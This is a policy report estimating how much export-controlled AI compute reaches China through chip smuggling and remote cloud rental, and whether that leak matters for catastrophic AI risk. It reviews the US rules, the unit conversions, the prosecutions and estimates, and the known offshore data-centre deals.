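# Whether smuggled chips and remote cloud access leak enough compute to matter for catastrophic AI risk

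## What the chip controls restrict and how leaked compute is measured

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and it later extended the restrictions to other countries under US arms embargo. Companies use these chips to train AI models, which means building them from data, and to run the finished models, which is called inference. Both uses require computing power, or "compute". Some of the restricted compute still reaches Chinese users because smugglers bring chips into the country and Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad.

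How much the leak matters depends on what the controls are meant to do. One hope is that they could guard against AI catastrophe in general. If every route to a catastrophe needs large numbers of scarce chips, whoever controls the chips can block all the routes at once without predicting which is the most dangerous. That works only while too little compute leaks to supply any of them. The size of the leak therefore has to be compared with what each route requires, because a number of chips that is trivial for one may be ample for another.

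According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the US government's stated aims for the controls were to keep the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of competitive capabilities, including in defence and intelligence. The government did not write the controls to reduce catastrophic AI risk, so a leak that officials could tolerate might still be too large for someone worried about catastrophe. It is also possible that a leak officials found unacceptable would be small enough not to worry that person.

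### From the October 2022 rule to the H200 licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. It released the first broad rule on 7 October 2022, and the limits on advanced computing chips took effect two weeks later (BIS, 2022). These limits covered the A100 and the H100, the leading AI chips of the American company Nvidia.

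Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just outside the rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, it made the A800 and H800 by slowing data transfer between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS based the test on a chip's total processing performance and performance density instead, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia then produced the H20, a cut-down H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory.

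The Trump administration blocked exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, as David Feith describes in a Hudson Institute piece. In August BIS approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. By then Beijing was reluctant about the sales, and Chinese authorities raised security concerns about the chip.

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much more ambitious scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which was later dropped. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes its three tiers. Eighteen close partners could have bought freely, while China and other embargoed countries would have faced an effective ban. Every other country could have imported chips up to a cap equal to roughly 50,000 H100s for the years 2025 to 2027, with ways to raise the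 cap or work around it through approved cloud companies. The rule would also have restricted Chinese access to cloud computing in third countries.

No part of the AI Diffusion Rule ever applied. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that officials would not enforce it. BIS removed most of the rule's text only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the global rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months.

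The next change loosened the controls. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formalised the change in licensing policy on 15 January 2026. Until then the bureau had presumed that it would deny any licence for such chips. Now it would consider applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are not, so the presumption of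 denial still applied to them.

Exporters had to meet many conditions. For each product, the total performance shipped to China could not exceed half of what American customers had received. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test every shipment, usually by sampling. The Chinese recipient had to vet anyone who would use the chips remotely, and the exporter had to give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

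In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

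### Which compute counts as leaked

Leaked compute here means export-controlled computing power that reaches users the controls were meant to deny. The simplest form is smuggling, in which someone moves controlled chips into a restricted country without the required licence. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by the nonprofit research group C4ADS, describes a contract under which a Chinese state institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Such a contract is good evidence of who has restricted chips but weaker evidence of how they arrived, because Chinese firms could lawfully import A100s until October 2022 and some of those chips have presumably been resold since.

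Remote access is harder to classify, because for years much of it broke no law. Export controls govern the movement of goods, and renting a chip over a network moves no goods. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes two resulting gaps. BIS could have set conditions on remote use when it licensed chips for data centres abroad, but it had not done so. It had few tools for data centres inside the United States, since a sale to a company operating there is not an export. After the January 2026 rule, BIS still presumed it would deny a controlled chip to a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia, for example, yet that company could rent the same chip from a nearby data centre.

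This report counts remote access by restricted users as leakage, including in the years when it was lawful. There is a case against calling it a leak if the government chose to allow it. Tan suggests that Washington may have done so because rented compute lets American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing, keeps customers for American suppliers, and allows Washington to threaten to cut off access later. But the question here concerns capability, and a developer who trains a model on rented Blackwell chips ends up with the model that the ban on buying those chips was supposed to prevent. The Bureau of Industry and Security eventually took this view too. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presented a new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, as a way to stop customers from using remote computing to get around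 the existing restrictions.

Licensed sales do not count as leaked compute. When BIS licenses H200s for China, the government has approved the buyers, knows roughly how many chips they receive, and can stop the sales. Reducing that quantity would take a change in policy rather than better enforcement. The same applies to the H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold while they were legal. Licensed chips still belong in the calculation, as part of the compute China has without any leak, because a licensed H200 performs exactly as well as a smuggled one.

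### H100-equivalents, TPP and FLOP

Because chips differ so much in computing power, analysts convert chip counts into a common unit. This report mostly uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), the amount of compute equal to one Nvidia H100. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, bases the unit on how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second according to its specifications. An 8-bit operation uses numbers stored in eight binary digits, and using fewer digits makes calculations faster but less precise. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 can perform 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about 0.66 H100e, while a Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system counts as 2.53.

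American regulators use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits it runs half as fast, and 989 × 16 gives nearly the same TPP. Dividing a legal threshold in TPP by 15,800 converts it to H100e. The January 2026 rule's ceiling of 21,000 TPP is about 1.3 H100e per chip, and the GB200's Blackwell chip, at about 40,000 TPP, is nearly twice the ceiling.

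One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it used. H100e and TPP instead measure the capacity to perform these operations.

News reports rarely give any of these figures. They usually give a sum of money or an amount of electric power, which then has to be converted. Epoch AI, for example, estimated the compute of the American developer Anthropic at the end of 2024 from its cloud spending, which was then running at about $3.6 billion a year. At $1.95 per H100e per hour, that rents about 209,000 H100e running continuously. Power can be converted at about 945 H100e per megawatt, the figure for a typical mix of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025.

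Estimates of compute based on power or spending are rough even in good conditions. Epoch AI used both methods to estimate OpenAI's compute. For the end of 2025 the results were close, at 1.74 million H100e from power and 1.64 million from spending. For the end of 2024, the spending method gave 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 from the power method, even though OpenAI had published its power capacity. Smugglers publish nothing, so any estimate of the compute they move will be less precise.

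H100e also doesn't capture differences between chips that can matter more than their speed, most clearly memory bandwidth. A model writing an answer has to fetch its parameters, the numbers set in training, from memory repeatedly, and the chip's arithmetic units often sit idle in the meantime. The H20 was therefore more valuable than its H100e rating suggests. Feith points out that its enhanced memory bandwidth made it useful for running AI on a large scale. BIS evidently saw the problem too, because in 2026 it put a ceiling on memory bandwidth beside the one on TPP.

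Estimates in H100e usually overstate the training value of chips with slow networking. Thousands of chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results, so a slow connection holds up all of them. The H800 counts as a full H100e because it matched the H100's computing speed, even though its connection to other chips was slower. A thousand chips scattered over twenty server rooms count the same as a thousand in one purpose-built cluster, though they are much less useful for training a single large model. Engineers who have written their code for Nvidia chips also lose time, and often some performance, when they move it to a rival such as Huawei's Ascend. An estimate in H100e is best treated as a ceiling on what the chips could do for training, and it is a fairly poor guide to how many users they could serve.

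### From chips to training runs

To compare a stock of chips with the needs of a training run, one has to turn capacity into work:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually deliver as useful arithmetic. They never reach all of it, because they spend time waiting for memory, for each other and for repairs. This report assumes 40%. It also uses the H100's 16-bit speed, 989 trillion operations per second, since developers have done much of their large-scale training at that precision. Ninety days contain 7,776,000 seconds, so one H100e yields

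989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

| Chips in one run (H100e) | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

Reasonable changes to these assumptions can shift the result by a factor of two or four, which matters only when a requirement is close to what the chips can supply. At 30% utilisation the yield per chip falls to 2.3 × 10^21, and at 50% it rises to 3.8 × 10^21. Training with 8-bit numbers might up to double the yield, and training for six months would double it again. The assumption that all the chips can work on the same run is more doubtful.

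The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, would have controlled exports of the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By the formula, a training run of that size takes about 32,500 H100e for 90 days. A country that had imported its full basic allowance of 50,000 H100s could have exceeded the threshold in that time by using most of them to train one model.

### Comparing the leak with each route to catastrophe

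Because supply and need are in the same unit, the compute each route to catastrophe needs can be compared with the compute available. Leaks change the outcome only if a route needs more compute than anyone can get lawfully, but no more than lawful and leaked compute combined. If lawful compute is enough, even a perfect ban on smuggling and remote access would not reduce the danger. If the route needs more than lawful and leaked compute combined, the controls still block it despite the leaks.

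Suppose, using invented figures, that a Chinese developer can gather 20,000 H100e lawfully and another 60,000 through leaks. In 90 days, the lawful chips could supply about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and all the chips together about 2.5 × 10^26. Stopping the leak would then prevent a danger that takes 10^26 FLOP to create. It would make no difference to a danger that takes 10^24 FLOP, because the lawful chips are enough to create it, or to one that takes 10^27, because even all the chips together are not enough.

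Here, a Chinese developer's lawful compute consists of Chinese-made chips, Nvidia chips bought before the controls covered them, chips too weak to need a licence, and licensed H200s. It excludes rented Blackwell chips, even for the years when renting them was legal, because including them would count the same compute as both lawful and leaked. The lawful supply also changes with policy. If Nvidia had kept selling China $2.4 billion of Hopper chips every quarter, some projects that now depend on leaked compute would soon have stopped needing it.

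The compute needed for a frontier training run, meaning one as large as the largest under way at the time, also grows each year, so a stock of chips that once sufficed soon falls short. Whether an attempt to slow the race between developers fails depends on how much compute the rival has relative to the side that is holding back, not on a fixed number of FLOP. A leak that would be negligible if the leader were developing at full speed therefore matters more as the leader slows down.

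## Estimating how many chips have been smuggled into China

Any estimate of chip smuggling into China has to start from detected shipments. Prosecutors, auditors and reporters have documented large quantities of restricted chips leaving the legal supply chain, but far fewer arriving in China. The amount that headlines report as smuggled is often the value of everything a suspect company bought, and there is weaker evidence of how much of that reached China.

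### Prosecutions and procurement records

The largest prosecution concerns AI servers, computers that typically hold eight chips each, made by the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from March 2026, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of these servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user, and sent massive quantities on to China. They give a dollar figure only for the servers sent between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million.

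The true amount is probably well above $510 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes prosecutors as saying that the company could not store or use so many servers, and that most of them went to China. The inspections also suggest a higher total. Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), but prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working replicas and that the real machines had already left. At eight chips each, 2,107 servers would hold about 17,000 chips.

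One of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed the company's Taiwan office, is still at large. Prosecutors have charged neither Supermicro nor Nvidia. Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that the scheme existed, but no trial has yet tested how much hardware it moved.

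Operation Gatekeeper, a case in Houston, is much smaller but is supported by stronger evidence. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s for Hao Global, the company at the centre of the case, and, based on a plea deal, believes these chips reached China.

Authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a Californian technology company, on 1 October 2026 (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The indictment accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, which has not been proven. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) adds that the alleged sales took place in 2023 and 2024 and went through Malaysia and Singapore. Two Malaysia-based shipping companies paid Lui's firm more than $176 million in ten months. One alleged order was for 27 servers, at about $7.6 million in total. At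 that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or roughly 8,500 chips.

Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers containing B300s, a later model in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China, EconoTimes reports. Those 74 would contain about 590 chips, or about 1,500 H100e if each B300 counts as about 2.5. A larger case in Singapore, against people linked to the company Aperia, involves about 10,000 chips, Epoch AI estimates. Alan Wei Zhaolun, an Aperia executive, pleaded not guilty, according to *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026).

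Most cases allege much the same method, involving a front company, a third country and false paperwork. Court outcomes vary more. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, with results including guilty pleas and a ruling that excluded key evidence.

C4ADS found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together, these purchases and shipments are worth less than 1% of what Supermicro's suspect customer spent. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so its totals almost certainly fall short of the real volume. They are better evidence that buyers with links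 to the Chinese state could still find restricted chips at the start of 2026 than of how many chips were smuggled.

### Megaspeed's unaccounted chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the hardest case to interpret and one of the two that most affect the total. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, including at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia catalogued the servers across Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI treats the difference of about 50,000 chips as possible smuggling.

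A chip that is unaccounted for has not necessarily gone to China, since it could be in a warehouse or in a data centre that Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed's internal records, which Reuters reviewed, list $13.3 billion of contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware, according to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The records do not show any hardware reaching China. The sum also includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals, so it is far larger than the value of the equipment that changed hands, as Stanciuc notes in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (2026).

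Some of the largest entries are agreements to supply a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, with computing power from data centres abroad. This creates a risk of double counting. A chip that Megaspeed kept in Malaysia and rented to a Chinese customer counts as remote access, and a chip that it sent to China counts as smuggling, but the same chip can't count as both at once.

A much bigger claim appeared in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* relays a report that Megaspeed's former head helped to secure Nvidia imports of that value and to move 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. That would be about 240,000 H100e, more than twice what Epoch AI attributes to Megaspeed. The claim is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Other H100 cases on Epoch AI's list imply a price of about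 $25,000 a chip, so 240,000 chips would cost $6 billion. The remaining $1.5 billion would not have paid for the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found, many of them presumably more expensive. Either one of the numbers is wrong or they cover different sets of companies. Until someone produces the underlying records, the claim justifies little more than widening the upper end of an estimate.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The US government put the company on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, citing concern about possible diversion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month over reports that Alice Huang had a relationship with him and helped to arrange smuggling deals, but he was back in the post 11 days later. Reuters could not verify those reports, according to AsiaOne.

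Nvidia used to dispute that there was a smuggling problem, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing the following month that smuggling was happening, and the Supermicro indictment has since made Huang's claim hard to maintain. More recently, Nvidia has made the narrower claims that its policy is to comply with export controls and that it is cooperating with the congressional investigations.

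Nvidia also says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025. US investigators had asked for its records of sales to the company that May, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Yet Bloomberg found that Megaspeed received another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the ban, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). Megaspeed also bought from server makers, so Nvidia may have stopped its own sales as it says. If so, the episode shows that a chip designer's own ban achieves little while other companies can resell its products.

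### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI has made the most detailed attempt to turn such cases into an estimate. Its researchers listed 12 alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts they knew had failed. The list totals about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI assumes that the full $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers contained about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, which are Blackwell chips equal to about 2.5 H100e each. That gives 141,000 H100e. For Megaspeed it assumes 50,000 chips, 80% of them B200s, which gives 111,000 H100e. Counting only the $510 million that prosecutors expressly allege in the Supermicro case, and leaving out Megaspeed, would reduce the total to about 59,000 H100e.

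The researchers do not take 282,000 at face value either. They let the Supermicro figure vary between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion and the Megaspeed figure between zero and 50,000 chips, and they apply a general discount, of about 20% at the median, because allegations can be false or exaggerated. Then they correct in the opposite direction for smuggling that nobody has detected:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected

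The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain number, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives a 90% interval, a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true figure under the model's assumptions.

The estimate depends by far the most on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI's median is about 25%, chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%. A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate changes with this rate. The right-hand column below counts three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the rest, then takes 80% of the sum. That leaves about 153,000 H100e before correcting for undetected chips.

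| Share of smuggling detected | Total if every allegation is right (H100e) | Total after discounting the allegations (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,130,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The discounted totals are close to the results of Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion, which has a median of about 530,000 H100e and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Assuming 80% detection instead of 10% divides the estimate by eight. The disagreement between the text and the footnote changes only the low end, by about 65,000 H100e.

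The 25% guess may be too low. Epoch AI argues that detection should be higher for chips than for goods such as drugs, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. In addition, the formula uses the share of smuggled compute that has been detected, which may differ from the share of smugglers caught. An operation that moves tens of thousands of chips has to deal with manufacturers, auditors, banks and shipping firms, and any of them may notice something. If the biggest operations are also the easiest to spot, investigators could have found most of the chips even if they missed most of the smugglers.

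The Lui case, however, suggests that Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases is incomplete. Prosecutors brought the case five months after Epoch AI published its estimate, and it concerns servers that allegedly left in 2023 and 2024. Its roughly 8,500 chips are a substantial addition to the list, which totals only about 30,000 H100e without Supermicro and Megaspeed. Other old cases have probably yet to surface, but it would take a great many of them to make up the missing three-quarters of the trade, unless another operation on the scale of Supermicro is still hidden.

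### Working back from the resale market

Another way to estimate the number of smuggled chips is to count those for sale in China. For *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, listings for servers averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for individual cards about 400. Taken literally, these figures imply that around 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. The researchers call the data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have reason to exaggerate.

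CNAS combined this with press reports in its own simulation of two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers, and cloud companies that order large numbers directly and send some of them on to China. Its median estimate was 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI's resale estimate, which borrows parts of the CNAS model, multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, which fits press reports that year. The *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumes that each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 vendors and 1,570 chips each, give 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about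 82% of smuggled chips pass through these vendors, and dividing by 0.82 gives a total of about 144,000.

Epoch AI's model allows for a surge in smuggling in 2025. When the United States blocked H20 sales to China that April, Chinese buyers lost a lawful source of chips and turned to the grey market. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips over the next three months, and that one seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of that. The model therefore assumes that individual vendors could sell up to about 40,000 chips a year during the ban.

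The resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The method multiplies the number of vendors by sales per vendor, so it would count a chip twice if one vendor sold it to another, who then sold it to a data centre. Epoch AI does not discuss this weakness.

Epoch AI gets its headline figure by averaging the two simulations draw by draw, with more weight on diversion. The median is 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of the AI compute inside China. At the upper end, smuggling would have supplied more compute than Chinese factories and lawful imports combined.

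The interval is probably too narrow. Averaging tends to cancel out extremes, because an unusually low draw from one method is usually averaged with a middling draw from the other. That is why the blended lower bound of 290,000 is higher than the lower bound of either method alone. This would be reasonable if the methods' errors were independent. But five cases appear on both of Epoch AI's lists, and the *Financial Times* report covers the same weeks in which prosecutors say that $510 million of Supermicro servers went to China, so the report and the prosecutors may be describing some of the same chips. If one of the methods is right but we don't know which, the plausible range is about 200,000 to about 2 million H100e. These problems affect the central estimate of several hundred thousand less than they affect the interval.

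### How far other estimates agree

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts the total at 452,000 H100e, with 140,000 for 2024 and 312,000 for 2025. The table gives medians in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
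| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (adapted from CNAS) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the difference comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. CNAS assumed that about a third of its 140,000 chips were A100s, which are worth only about 0.3 H100e each, so its estimate converts to 103,000 H100e. ChinaTalk counted each of those chips as a full H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more chips than ChinaTalk does (280,000 against 216,000), including more Blackwells. The evidence for the Blackwells is decent, because the *Financial Times* found that the B200 was the most sought-after model on the grey market, and the Supermicro indictment also names it.

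The three estimates agree within their errors, but they share sources, so their agreement provides less support than independent estimates would. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, and all three depend on the same few newspaper investigations. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose by 30%, from 240,000 H100e, after the Supermicro indictment came out.

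Trade statistics can be used to check smuggling estimates without relying on brokers or prosecutors. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could easily produce this gap. A smuggler in Malaysia has to hide where the servers are going, but selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the importer has less reason to lie to customs.

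If the missing $3.2 billion consisted entirely of AI servers, at the prices and with the mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes for Supermicro, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e. Smuggled servers often cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which would reduce the estimate to between 90,000 and 120,000. The gap could also have innocent causes. Customs agencies usually record imports by country of origin, so if a Malaysian factory sells a server through Hong Kong, China may record it as a Malaysian import while Malaysia does not record it as an export to China. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. The comparison makes a very small smuggling trade less plausible. Since Malaysia is only one of several routes, the comparison is also consistent with a total in the hundreds of thousands of H100e, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 300,000 from a million.

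### Why smuggling may have fallen in 2026

Erich Grunewald, who built the CNAS model with Tim Fist, expects far less smuggling in 2026, about 20,000 B300-equivalents (some 50,000 H100e). Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is nearly ten times as large.

Weaker demand can explain some of the drop. The H20 ban, which the United States lifted in July 2025, caused much of that year's rush. From January 2026 Chinese companies could hope for licensed H200s, though few arrived before the autumn, and until November they could legally rent Blackwell chips abroad. A company that can rent the best chips has less reason to pay a smuggler's mark-up for machines that come without the manufacturer's support.

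The supply of smuggled chips has also been disrupted. Prosecutors have broken up the alleged Supermicro scheme, and Nvidia says it no longer sells to Megaspeed. How much this matters depends, again, on the detection rate. If investigators had found only a quarter of the trade, closing every known channel would leave the other three-quarters running, and a 90% fall would need another cause as well. If Supermicro and Megaspeed made up most of the trade, losing them could account for most of the fall. Grunewald's forecast is therefore more plausible if Epoch AI's 2025 figure is somewhat too high.

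Even an accurate forecast for 2026 might soon be out of date. In November Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, and within days the new BIS rule restricted remote access. Both changes make smuggling more attractive by limiting the alternatives. Chips already in China keep working, so even a slow year of smuggling adds slightly to the stock. If Epoch AI's median is right, 50,000 more H100e would raise the cumulative total by about 8%.

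## Estimating how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies probably get more restricted compute by renting it abroad than by smuggling chips into China. ChinaTalk's median estimates are about 1.03 million H100e rented and 452,000 smuggled. There is less evidence for the rental figure. Smuggling is a crime, so researchers can work from indictments, plea deals and inspection records. Renting was largely lawful until November 2026, so companies did not have to declare it and prosecutors had little reason to investigate it.

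### Who owns the chips and who uses them

An offshore rental often involves three companies. One owns the building and supplies power and cooling, another owns the servers, and the third uses the servers over a network. For example, *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026) describes a planned deal in which Aolani Cloud would own and operate a cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia and lease the capacity to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The chips would not enter China, and ByteDance would not own them.

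Chinese companies have also been building their own data centres in Southeast Asia for about two years, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). But BIS would probably have refused them restricted chips there, so the simplest lawful way to use such chips was to let a foreign company own the servers.

Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years. 황 (2026) explains in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다* that developers want commitments of that length because they borrow to build and use the expected rent to get the loans. DayOne, a data centre company in Singapore, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters takes to be ByteDance. In October, DayOne secured about $3.7 billion more to expand in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

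A customer may sign for capacity well before anyone installs the chips, so adding up signed deals overstates how much compute is in use on a given day.

The export controls did not cover renting compute because it moved no goods. Nvidia defended the practice in a statement carried by Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, saying that the rules were designed to let companies build and run clouds outside the controlled countries. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, an older analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, concluded that BIS arguably had authority over the cloud service itself if "US persons" took part in selling it. If none did, BIS had no means of stopping a data centre from serving Chinese customers.

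Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States, and Tan thinks some probably do. He suspects that most prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that a Chinese company can also lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

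### The known deals

Reporters and company filings have revealed chip counts for only a few deals. The table converts them at 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip.

| Customer | Supplier or place | Blackwell chips | H100e | Status in the latest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle, Johor | Perhaps 250,000 at full size | 625,000 | Partly a forecast; number running unknown |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 | 90,000 | Planned in March 2026 |
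| Tencent | Cloud provider in Japan | 15,000 | 37,500 | Agreed in December 2025 |
| INF Tech | Data centre in Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,800 | Running by November 2025 |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | Over 2,000 | Over 5,000 | Running in 2025 |
| Alibaba | Southeast Asia | Unknown | Unknown | Running by November 2025 |

ByteDance dominates the list. Its plan with Aolani was for 500 of Nvidia's rack-scale systems, each with 72 chips, at a total cost of about $2.5 billion. ByteDance intended to use them for AI research and development outside mainland China. The March 2026 reports describe a plan, so these 90,000 H100e do not belong in a count of running chips without further evidence.

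The cluster that Oracle, the American cloud company, has been building with ByteDance in Johor could eventually hold the equivalent of 250,000 of Nvidia's B300s, more than four times the H100e of the other counted deals combined. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview about the AI Diffusion Rule, SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel said ByteDance was already a top customer at both Oracle and Google. SemiAnalysis's *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* listed Johor among the giant AI clusters that the rule might disrupt.

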